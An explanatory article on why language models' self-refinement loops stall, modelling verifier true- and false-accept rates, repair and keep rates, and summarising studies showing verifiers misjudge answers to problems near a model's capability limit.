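# Why language models' self-refinement loops stall when the verifier can no longer tell right answers from wrong

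## What a self-refinement loop is and what it needs from its verifier

In a self-refinement loop, a large language model answers a problem, receives a judgement on the answer and revises it, several times if necessary. The model that writes and revises the answer is the generator, and whatever judges the answer without seeing the reference answer is the verifier. The verifier is often the same model under a different prompt, but it can also be a separately trained model, a suite of software tests or a program that checks formal proofs. The model's parameters stay fixed while the loop runs, so *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) classes such loops as "inference refinement", separate from the stages of self-improvement that gather training data and update the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026)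 further distinguishes methods that only spend more computation on the current problem from methods that produce something lasting, such as a memory.

Researchers use these loops on problems that a single attempt seldom solves. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built one for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems with each of three commercial models. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when they picked the best of 32 independent attempts. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a similar design in Aletheia, an agent for research-level mathematics that has a separate generator, verifier and reviser.

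On harder problems, many loops stop improving after a few rounds. This can happen because the verifier cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, or because the generator cannot repair an answer that the verifier has correctly rejected.

### One problem through the loop

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) defines the steps formally and includes a problem that makes them easy to follow. A sequence begins 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The task is to find the sequence's limit, rounded down to an integer.

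In round 0 the generator writes a first solution. Here it took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2020 terms, 1010.5, and answered 1010. The right answer is 1347. Each starting term must be weighted by the number of later averages it enters before it drops out of the window, which ranges from 1 for the term 1 to 2020 for the term 2020. The weighted average is (1² + 2² + … + 2020²) / (1 + 2 + … + 2020), which is exactly 1347.

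Next the verifier reads the problem and the solution and returns feedback, which consists of a verdict (accept or reject) and a critique explaining what is wrong. Wu and Raghunathan gave this same solution to two verifiers. The first, a small open model called Qwen3-8B with no special training, accepted the solution, which would end a loop with a wrong answer. The second, the same model after training to find errors, rejected the solution, and its critique identified the false assumption that the limit equals the average of the first 2020 terms.

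After a rejection, the generator receives the problem, its old solution and the critique, and writes a new solution for the verifier to judge. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after a fixed number of rounds, up to 20 in Wu and Raghunathan's experiments. In the example, the critique identifies the bad assumption but doesn't give the correct weighting, so the generator would still have to find it.

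The verdict and critique can also contradict each other. On a counting problem whose answer is 48, the untrained verifier correctly rejected an answer of 54 but then produced a critique in support of 54, so the verdict came with no usable advice.

Practical systems add safeguards to this basic loop. Huang and Yang have the model improve its solution once before the verifier first checks it. An optional step reviews the verifier's critique and deletes complaints that turn out to be unfounded. Their pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times.

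Two related methods depend on the same verdicts. In repeated sampling with selection, the generator writes many independent answers and the system submits one that the verifier accepts. A memory bank, such as the one in *TMAS* (Wu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), stores intermediate conclusions that the verifier has approved and errors that it has identified, and the generator reads both in later attempts.

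### Rates for the verifier and the generator

Two rates describe a verifier's verdicts. The true-accept rate, T, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-accept rate, F, is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Papers usually call T the true positive rate, and many report the true negative rate, 1 − F, instead of F.

Discriminative power is how well the verdicts separate correct answers from wrong ones. Two measures of it are the ratio T/F and balanced accuracy, which is the average of T and 1 − F. For a verifier that gives scores, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. When T equals F, the verdicts have no discriminative power, so the ratio is 1 and balanced accuracy is one half, the same as guessing.

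T and F depend on the generator as well as the verifier. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example that a verifier can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". The wrong answers in a refinement loop tend to be plausible, like "London", because they are a capable model's best attempts. A false-accept rate measured on one generator's mistakes may therefore not hold for another's.

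For the generator, pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, and coverage is the probability that at least one of N attempts is correct. If a problem has pass@1 equal to p and attempts are independent, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Using an average pass@1 in this formula can overstate coverage when problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured per-problem solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

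Those 44 problems lie at the model's capability limit, where its chance of a correct answer per attempt is near zero. Wu and Raghunathan's "Hardest" set follows this idea and contains problems that Qwen3-8B failed in all 32 trial attempts. These failures do not prove that the true chance is zero, since a problem with a pass@1 of 5% would produce 32 straight failures about one time in five. A lucky attempt may therefore solve some of these problems, but it helps only if the verifier recognises the answer as correct. Iyengar also separates producing a correct answer from recognising it, writing the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists.

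Two more rates describe revision. The repair rate, r, is the chance that revising a rejected wrong answer makes it correct. The keep rate, k, is the chance that revising a rejected correct answer leaves it correct. A low r can stall a loop even when every verdict is right.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a verifier accepts 85% of correct answers and also 85% of wrong ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, it will accept about 850 answers, and about 5% of those will be correct. That is the same share as before, so the verifier does no better than accepting 85% of answers at random. A long critique or a stated certainty of 95% is informative only if it accompanies correct answers more often than wrong ones.

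Plain accuracy can hide this. A verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate when only 5% of answers are right, and one that accepts everything is 85% accurate when 85% are right. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy. Verifier gain is zero whenever T equals F.

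Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted answers that are correct. In terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, it reads:

odds of being correct after acceptance = odds before × T/F

A fairly good verifier might have T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, so that T/F is 4.5. If pass@1 is 40%, 1,000 answers include 400 correct and 600 wrong ones. The verifier accepts 360 of the correct answers and 120 of the wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. If pass@1 is 5%, there are 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The verifier now accepts 45 correct answers and 190 wrong ones, so only 19% of the accepted answers are correct.

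| pass@1 | Share of accepted answers that are correct, at T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 | T/F needed for that share to reach 90% | Wrong answers the verifier may accept, if T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 13.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 20% | 53% | 36 | 1 in 40 |
| 5% | 19% | 171 | 1 in 190 |
| 1% | 4% | 891 | 1 in 990 |

The second column describes one verifier with fixed error rates. Its acceptances become less reliable as problems get harder, because wrong answers come to outnumber right ones so heavily that even a modest F lets through more wrong answers than there are right ones to find. A verifier therefore needs to be more discriminating on hard problems even if its error rates stay the same. Those rates may well get worse too. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the true-accept rate falls as problems get harder, with no consistent change in the rejection of wrong answers.

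When pass@1 is low, lowering F, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, helps much more than raising T, the rate at which it accepts correct ones. With pass@1 at 5%, T at 0.9 and F at 0.2, 19% of accepted answers are correct. Raising T to 1 increases that share to 21%, while halving F to 0.1 increases it to 32%.

For a fixed problem and fixed error rates, this share is also the precision ceiling, which selection among accepted answers cannot exceed no matter how many answers the generator draws. In a refinement loop, the calculation applies unchanged to the first verdict. In later rounds, the starting odds are those of the revised answers, so they depend on the repair and keep rates.

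### The hope that checking is easier than solving

The case for letting a model judge its own answers rests on an old intuition, which *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states as "verification is easier than generation". If that holds, a model that solves a problem only 5% of the time may still judge its answers to that problem better than chance.

The intuition plainly holds for factoring. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is exceptionally hard, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty (Newsroom America, *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears*, 2026). In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. The much longer RSA-2048 is still out of reach of classical computers (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days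 After RSA-260*, 2026). When rumours of a fast factoring method circulated in November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the claim that an AI laboratory had a practical one (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026).

Checking a proposed factorisation takes one multiplication. A program that multiplies the factors and compares the product with the original number is a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer to the problem as stated to it. Its F is zero, so an acceptance is conclusive at any pass@1 above zero. A language model that works through the same multiplication in text can make mistakes, so it does not offer the same guarantee.

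Other tasks have no easy way to check an answer. Lu and colleagues contrast Sudoku, where a checker only has to look for repeated digits, with specialist questions, where verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

It is doubtful whether finding the gap in a plausible proof is easier than solving the problem. Wu and Raghunathan list typical flaws: a missed boundary case, an invalid reduction, a lemma used outside its hypotheses. To notice a missing case, the verifier must work out which cases there are, which is part of solving the problem. Huang and Yang's verifier separates critical errors, which break the chain of logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. To judge a gap, the verifier must decide whether someone could fill it, and the surest way to find out is to fill it. Huang and Yang add that a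 minor gap may not even be well defined, since what one reader considers a gap another may consider a concise argument. In Wu and Raghunathan's work, a model that could not find a flaw unaided could often locate it when shown a reference solution, which suggests that it had failed because it lacked the solution.

There is evidence that models can tell right steps from wrong ones in their own solutions. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on frontier mathematics, uses human annotations to compare how many steps of a solution a model gets right with how many steps of that same solution it judges correctly. The second figure was consistently higher, whereas a verifier that accepted every step would only match the first. This is weaker evidence about whole proofs, because one false step can invalidate a proof, and a verifier that judges nineteen of twenty steps correctly can still miss the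 false one and accept the proof. Huang and Yang found that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but this was an impression from long use, which they did not measure.

Song and colleagues turned the intuition into a quantity, the generation-verification gap: how much a generator's expected accuracy rises when its answers are filtered or reweighted by a verifier's judgements. In their notation,

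gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

where f is the generator, g the verifier, û_g the score that g gives an answer, w a function that turns the score into a weight, and J the expected accuracy. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures what the model can gain from its own verdicts. If the weight is simply 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, then on a single problem with pass@1 equal to p the definition becomes

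gap = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

For p strictly between 0 and 1, the gap is positive if and only if T exceeds F. The verifier in the worked example has a gap of 35 percentage points at a pass@1 of 40% and 14 points at 5%. If T and F stay fixed and F is above zero, the gap approaches zero as p does.

Other authors use the term differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) calls the gap positive when the answer selected from several attempts is correct more often than a single attempt, even if the selector is a plain majority vote. Davidson and colleagues separate factual, computational and aesthetic gaps, on the grounds that recognising a capital city, checking a calculation and preferring better prose are different abilities. Song and colleagues' definition applies most directly to a loop's verdicts, but it covers only filtering. A model with a large gap can still have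 a repair rate of zero if its verdicts help choose among answers but its revisions fix nothing.

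## How verifier errors limit what repeated refinement can reach

Unlike filtering, revision changes the answers, correcting some and introducing errors into others. Over many rounds, accuracy moves towards the level at which corrections and new errors cancel out, and the verifier's mistakes affect both.

### The level at which accuracy settles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this level from two probabilities that *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after one more round. The critique score, CS, is the chance that one more round makes a wrong answer correct. The correct answers after round t are the ones that survived the round plus the ones that it fixed:

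Accₜ = CL × Accₜ₋₁ + CS × (1 − Accₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when Accₜ equals Accₜ₋₁. Solving for that value, which Yang and colleagues call Upp, gives

Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting Upp from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to Upp by the same factor, a = CL − CS. After t rounds, therefore,

Accₜ = Upp − a^t × (Upp − Acc₀)

Suppose CL is 0.97, CS is 0.16 and 10% of the first answers are correct. Then Upp is 84% and a is 0.81. Accuracy rises to 24% after one round, 58% after five and 83% after twenty. A different starting accuracy would change the initial gap, but accuracy would still approach 84%.

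Although Upp is short for "upper bound", it can also lie below the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues show this with Llama3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. When they prompted the model for another round with "Are you sure?", it abandoned so many correct answers that accuracy fell towards that limit.

To test the formula, they measured CL and CS in a single round, predicted the rest of the curve and compared it with five rounds of actual self-correction. The tests covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and included school mathematics, programming and yes-or-no questions. The predicted curves were close to the measured ones. In a separate test, they set the starting accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct to values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time.

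The derivation assumes that CL and CS stay constant from round to round and that the model sees only its latest answer. Yang and colleagues checked the first assumption on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where both rates barely moved. Their loop had no separate verifier, because they prompted for a revision by asking the question again. A low CS in such a test could mean either that the model judged its wrong answer correct or that it tried to fix the answer and failed.

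### Separating the verdict from the revision

An elementary extension, which is not in Yang and colleagues' paper, removes this ambiguity. It assumes that the generator revises an answer only if the verifier rejects it. A correct answer then survives a round in one of two ways: the verifier accepts it, with probability T, or the verifier wrongly rejects it and the revision happens to keep it correct, with probability (1 − T)k. A wrong answer becomes correct only if the verifier rejects it and the generator repairs it. So

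CL = T + (1 − T)k

CS = (1 − F)r

The figures in the example above come from the fairly good verifier of the previous section, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, and a generator with k = 0.7 and r = 0.2. Putting the two expressions into the formula for Upp and writing the result as odds gives

Upp / (1 − Upp) = (1 − F)/(1 − T) × r/(1 − k)

The fraction (1 − F)/(1 − T) depends only on the verifier. It is how many times as often the verifier rejects a wrong answer as a correct one, which is 8 in the example. The fraction r/(1 − k) depends only on the generator, and is its chance of repairing a wrong answer divided by its chance of spoiling a correct one. The ratio of rejections matters in refinement because the loop changes an answer only after the verifier rejects it. For selection among finished answers, the ratio of acceptances, T/F, matters instead.

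If T equals F, the verifier's fraction is 1 and drops out:

Upp = r / (r + 1 − k)

This is the level that the generator would reach by revising answers picked at random. With r = 0.2 and k = 0.7 it is 40%, whether the verifier accepts 1% of all answers or 99% of them. The acceptance rate does change the speed. When T equals F, each round closes a share (1 − T)(1 − k + r) of the remaining distance. That share is half if the verifier rejects everything, 7.5% if it accepts 85% of answers, and 0.5% if it accepts 99%. Starting from 10%, twenty rounds take these three loops to 40%, 34% and 13%. The loop with the most lenient verifier would appear to have stalled at 13%, although it is still rising slowly towards 40%.

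The break-even point for a single round follows from the same quantities. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the change in accuracy is exactly the share of answers corrected minus the share corrupted, whatever the cause. With accuracy p before the round, the round helps only if

(1 − p)(1 − F)r > p(1 − T)(1 − k)

At 95% accuracy, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so a round of refinement can lower accuracy even if it spoils only a small share of the correct answers. On hard problems, where accuracy might be 10%, there are nine wrong answers for every correct one, and a round can raise accuracy even if it spoils a large share of the correct answers. The greater risk on these problems is that the verifier accepts wrong answers or the generator cannot repair them.

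### Loops that stop at the first acceptance

The formulas so far describe a loop that rechecks every answer in every round, including those it accepted before. Many loops, including Wu and Raghunathan's, instead stop as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, so a wrong answer that passes once is never corrected.

Let c be the chance that the loop ends with a correct answer when its current answer is correct, and w the same chance when its current answer is wrong. Following each answer through one verdict and one revision gives two equations:

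c = T + (1 − T) × [k × c + (1 − k) × w]

w = (1 − F) × [r × c + (1 − r) × w]

Their solution is

c = T × [F + (1 − F)r] / D

w = T × (1 − F)r / D

where D = F × [1 − (1 − T)k] + T × (1 − F)r. If a share p of first answers is correct, the share correct at the end is p × c + (1 − p) × w. Unlike Upp, this result depends on the starting accuracy.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 first answers are correct, and k is again 0.7 and r is 0.2. The good verifier accepts 90 of the correct answers and 180 of the wrong ones. It sends back 10 correct answers, of which 7 stay correct, and 720 wrong ones, of which the generator repairs 144. The verifier next checks these 730 answers, of which 151 are now correct. That is 21%, about twice the original share. When the loop has finished with every problem, c is 0.98 and w is 0.44, so about 491 of the 1,000 final answers are correct.

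If the verifier instead accepts 85% of all answers, correct or not, it immediately accepts 85 correct answers and 765 wrong ones, and the generator can revise only the remaining 150. The loop ends with about 124 correct answers. The table gives both results, the corresponding results for a generator that repairs only one wrong answer in fifty, and the level Upp for a loop that keeps judging.

| Verifier | Repair rate r | Correct at the end, stopping at first acceptance | Upp, judging again every round |
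|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.9, F = 0.2 | 0.2 | 49% | 84% |
| T = F = 0.85 | 0.2 | 12% | 40% |
| T = 0.9, F = 0.2 | 0.02 | 16% | 35% |
| T = F = 0.85 | 0.02 | 10% | 6% |

False acceptances add up over rounds. The good verifier accepts only 20% of the wrong answers it checks, but the loop still ends by accepting a wrong answer on 56% of the problems where the first answer was wrong. When r is 0.02, that figure is 93%, because an unrepaired wrong answer keeps returning to the verifier until it passes.

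The gap between the two right-hand columns assumes that the verifier might notice an error when it judges an accepted answer again. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the loop does no better than if it had stopped at the first acceptance, and the 84% in the first row would drop to 49%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots (2026)* distinguishes errors that a verifier can detect from errors in its blind region, which set a minimum error rate. It models loops that retrain a model rather than revise an answer, but the same distinction would matter here, because an F of 0.2 could mean that every wrong answer has a one-in-five chance of passing each time it is judged, or that a fifth of wrong answers always pass.

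Some pipelines require several acceptances, and Huang and Yang's requires five. If the five verdicts were independent, a wrong answer would pass them all with probability F^5. For the good verifier, that probability is 0.0003, and its result with r = 0.2 would rise from 49% to almost 100%. The uninformative verifier would improve only from 12% to 22%, because correct answers would fail the stricter test just as often as wrong ones. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a general limit for this design without its rule for giving up on a problem. If F^5 is at least the repair rate, a loop that starts from a wrong answer has at most an even chance of ending with a correct one. An F of 0.85 meets that condition for any repair rate up to 0.44.

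Liu and colleagues also tried a loop that revises every time, whatever the verifier's verdict. They took nine problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve by majority vote over 128 attempts. They ran 64 parallel loops of up to 80 rounds on each problem and took a vote among the answers from late rounds. This solved five of the nine problems, while a version of Huang and Yang's loop, which stops on a verdict, solved two. False acceptance explains only part of that difference, because the stopping loop also gave up after ten rejections in a row, and Liu and colleagues found that this limited it more in practice than false acceptance did. Voting also helped, because correct answers to a problem agree with one another and wrong ones usually differ, so a vote can succeed even when fewer than half the loops are right.

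But continuing for longer can lower accuracy. In the last row of the table, the verdicts carry no information, and revision is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to repair a wrong one. Accuracy there falls from 10% to 6% in the loop that keeps judging, whereas stopping early protects the few correct answers.

### Two causes of a stall

Either a weak verifier or a weak generator is enough to stall a loop. In the table, replacing the uninformative verifier with the good one raises the result from 12% to 49% when r is 0.2, but only from 10% to 16% when r is 0.02. Even with a perfect verifier, a loop that starts at 10% would reach only 19% after five rounds and 40% after twenty when r is 0.02, compared with 71% and 99% when r is 0.2. If r were zero, the loop would stay at 10%.

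Even a generator that corrects every rejected wrong answer (r = 1) cannot make up for a verifier that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. With T = F = 0.85, the loop still ends at only 22%, because the verifier accepts most wrong answers, so they are never revised.

Finding out which cause is at work requires changing one part of the loop while keeping the rest fixed. *Verification Mirage (2026)* did this in a five-turn loop that answered questions about medical images, replacing an ordinary prompted verifier with one called MirageCheck. Among cases that began with a wrong answer, the share in which the verifier accepted a wrong answer at some point fell from 88% to 43%. The original loop was therefore ending many cases by accepting wrong answers. How much the change can improve accuracy depends on the repair rate, since the newly rejected answers still need fixing.

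In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed verifier error by checking each answer against the reference and sending back only the wrong ones, so in effect T was 1 and F was 0. A second model, which had seen the correct answer, wrote the critique without revealing it. Accuracy still levelled off, usually after two to four of the ten rounds, and stayed below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. With perfect verdicts and any constant repair rate above zero, it should have approached 100%, and false acceptance cannot explain the shortfall. Some of the critiques were faulty, but Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the persistent errors to models that failed to act on clear and accurate ones.

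Their results also show that the two causes are partly linked, because the repair rate depends on the critique. On AIME problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73% with detailed critiques, about 27 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A verifier that cannot locate errors therefore limits refinement both by accepting wrong answers and by giving the generator little help in fixing the ones it rejects. The worked example uses the same r for both verifiers, so it probably understates the advantage of the better one.

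*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) provides rough evidence on repair rates. In the study, models reviewed their own answers or debated with other models, across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases. For GPT-4.1 in debates, the figure was 67% on graduate-level science questions and 84% on AIME. These percentages do not translate directly into r, because they cover only answers that changed, whatever the reason, and a rejected answer can also come back unchanged. They do suggest that models often notice a mistake without then reaching a correct answer.

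### Where the simple model breaks down

The formulas treat all problems as equally hard, but an average repair rate can hide problems that the generator will never fix. Suppose a loop starts with 100 correct answers out of 1,000, and a perfect verifier rejects the 900 wrong ones. The generator can repair half of these with probability 0.4 per round and the other half not at all. The average repair rate in the first round is 0.2, which would eventually bring accuracy to 100% if it stayed constant. But as repairable answers leave the pool, the average drops to 0.15 in the second round and 0.11 in the third. Accuracy stalls at 55%, with the verifier and generator unchanged, because only the answers that the generator can't repair are left.

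Liu and colleagues saw such differences even among the five hard AIME problems that their method solved. The share of correct answers quickly levelled off on four of them, at a high level for two and with many answers still wrong for the other two. It was still rising slowly on the fifth after 80 rounds.

Average rates also become less reliable when the mix of problems changes. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, then solve them again after reading another model's solution. Correction and corruption rates averaged over all levels predicted the final accuracy to within 0.8 percentage points on a fresh set with the same mix. When the test set contained only one level, the average prediction error rose to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. Rates measured on an ordinary benchmark are therefore a poor guide to problems near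 the capability limit.

Rates can drift for other reasons too. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a model with the same four quantities under different names, which they measured in the first round of several loops. In one loop, the small model Qwen2.5-3B revised its answers to school mathematics problems, with r at 0.42 and k at 0.98. If every answer is revised regardless of the verdict, those rates imply about 94% accuracy after five rounds, but the measured accuracy was 87.5%. In a harsher test, the reviser received a copy of the problem with altered numbers or conditions, and k fell to 0.21. The first-round rates then imply a level of about 29%, but accuracy fell from 70% to 12%. In both cases, the rates must have worsened after the first round.

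Wu and colleagues object that Yang and colleagues' formula cannot describe a loop whose accuracy rises to a peak and then declines. This is true when CL exceeds CS, because accuracy then moves steadily towards Upp from one side. But Wu and colleagues' own equation has the same form when its rates are constant, so it cannot produce such a peak either. In their demonstration, accuracy declined after they began corrupting the reviser's copy of the problem in the third round, which changed the rates.

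How much refinement helps also depends on the kind of error a model makes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction (2026)* reports that a DeepSeek model's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while the rates for GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept rising through the third round, to 68% and 61%. It suggests this is because stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, and another look can fix a slip more easily than a wrong approach.

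The two-state model also assumes that whether the next answer is correct depends only on whether the current one is. But one wrong proof may need only an extra case while another rests on an idea that cannot work, and these differences carry over into the next draft. Many loops also show the generator its earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues included every previous answer and critique in the prompt, yet on multiple-choice questions the models often repeated one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Reitich tested the assumption by chaining two different operations and checking whether their separately measured rates predicted the combined result. Within each set of problems the prediction was close on average, but for some types of problem a transition probability was off by as much as 13 percentage points.

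## Why models misjudge the problems they cannot solve

T and F change with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer, although the calculations so far treated them as fixed for a given verifier and generator. As problems approach a model's capability limit, T tends to fall, and F can rise until the verdicts carry little or no information.

### Checking an answer by solving the problem again

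*Variation in Verification* measured these changes with 14 open models and GPT-4o, each used as both generator and verifier. The 12 benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the average success rate of all 15 models defined the problem's difficulty. The verifiers then judged eight of each model's answers to each problem, four correct and four wrong where possible. They rejected correct answers more often on harder problems.

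In one problem from the study, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and returning either of those two restores the match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The 15 models solved this problem in only 7.5% of attempts, but a small Qwen model got it right. GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, assumed that Bob had to return one particular ball. It arrived at 1/5, although its own argument would have given 1/6, and rejected the correct answer because it did not match.

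To find out how common this is, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read GPT-4o's explanations of its verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. Faulty re-solving is therefore a major cause, though GPT-4.1-mini didn't find it in most cases. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to matter much. Qwen2.5-72B still rejected more correct answers on harder problems when told to solve each problem before judging or to grade the solution step by step.

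A simple model, which is not in the study, shows what re-solving does to both error rates. Suppose the verifier ignores the candidate's reasoning, solves the problem itself and accepts the candidate only if the final answers match. Let s be the chance that the verifier solves the problem, and let m be the chance that its answer matches the generator's when both are wrong. If the problem has one correct answer and the two attempts are independent, then

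T = s

F = (1 − s)m

| s, which equals T | F if m = 0.05 | T/F if m = 0.05 | F if m = 0.4 | T/F if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 180 | 0.04 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 20 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 |

T, the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, falls along with the verifier's own ability to solve the problem. F, the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, stays low if wrong answers rarely match and rises steeply if they often do. When T/F is below 1, the verifier's acceptance is evidence that the answer is wrong.

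Wrong answers often coincide on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a verifier accepts only answers that match its own, never solves a question with three options, and splits its wrong answers evenly between the two wrong options. It will reject every correct answer and accept half of the wrong ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.25. *Variation in Verification* found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options, and gives this explanation.

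The generator's and verifier's errors often coincide when one model plays both roles. If the verifier checks an answer by solving the problem the same way the generator did, its chance of accepting that answer equals its chance of producing it again. A model that reaches the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time would accept each answer at the same rate it produces it.

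Real verifiers also read the working, so their error rates don't follow these formulas exactly. A verifier can catch a mistake it would have made itself, but only if the mistake is visible in the working.

### Wrong answers without visible flaws

Verifiers reject wrong answers from some models far more often than from others. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B, so F, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Harder problems cannot explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. With F at 0.83, T/F cannot exceed 1.2 even if the verifier accepts every correct answer. If an answer had a 5% chance of being right, the verifier's acceptance would then raise that chance to at most 6%.

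Weak generators often make mistakes that a verifier can find without solving the problem. In one of the study's examples, two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, but then counted those cases as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this self-contradictory solution.

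The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to look for three such surface errors in wrong solutions: self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger generators contained these errors less often. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the incomplete list. The later steps look correct, so the verifier has to detect the missing case on its own.

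In a refinement loop, a better generator produces more correct answers, but its remaining wrong answers are harder to catch. Revision probably makes them even harder to catch, because it removes the flaws that the critique points out and leaves those that the verifier missed.

A stronger verifier is better at judging answers to hard problems, but only up to a point. On mathematics problems with an average success rate between 10% and 30%, balanced accuracy rose at first with the verifier's own ability to solve problems, then levelled off near 0.65. For example, on problems with a success rate between 20% and 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of them and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy kept rising almost in proportion to the verifier's ability.

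Judging by the simple model, Qwen3-32B should have done better. A verifier that solved 60% of the problems and only compared final answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 0.8 if its wrong answers never matched the generator's. For balanced accuracy to drop to 0.7, their answers would have to match half the time when both were wrong. If they matched less often, reading the candidate's reasoning must have made the verdicts worse. Solving ability doesn't guarantee good verdicts on easy problems either. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1.

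Verifiers with the same balanced accuracy of 0.65 can affect a loop quite differently. Let T be the share of correct answers a verifier accepts and F the share of wrong answers it accepts. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 only fixes T − F at 0.3. With T = 0.35 and F = 0.05, the verifier rejects most correct answers, but its acceptance raises an answer's chance of being right from 5% to 27%. With T = 0.95 and F = 0.65, acceptance raises that chance only to 7%.

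The levelling-off may end once models pass a threshold that the tested ones had not reached. The study attributes it to the fact that even its best verifiers solved at most about 60% of these problems, and suggests that reliable verification requires a higher solve rate. A model that solved nearly all of them might judge them well, but the problems would then no longer be near the limit of its ability.

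### High scores for problems a model never solves

In the *TMAS* paper, Wu and colleagues examined how a model judges solutions to problems at the limit of its ability. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, as both generator and verifier in a refinement system with shared memory. They tested it on 50 problems from an olympiad-level benchmark, each of which the same model had solved at most once in eight attempts. In each of 20 rounds, the system wrote eight solutions per problem and the verifier scored each solution eight times as 0, 0.5 or 1, for a total of 160 solutions and 1,280 scores per problem.

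Wu and colleagues then separated the problems for which at least one solution had reached the correct final answer from those the model had never solved. The verifier gave the never-solved problems higher scores, averaging 0.854 compared with 0.744 for the others (p = 0.006). Wu and colleagues conclude that generation and verification share a capability boundary, so on the hardest problems the model writes plausible but flawed solutions and cannot find the flaws when it checks them.

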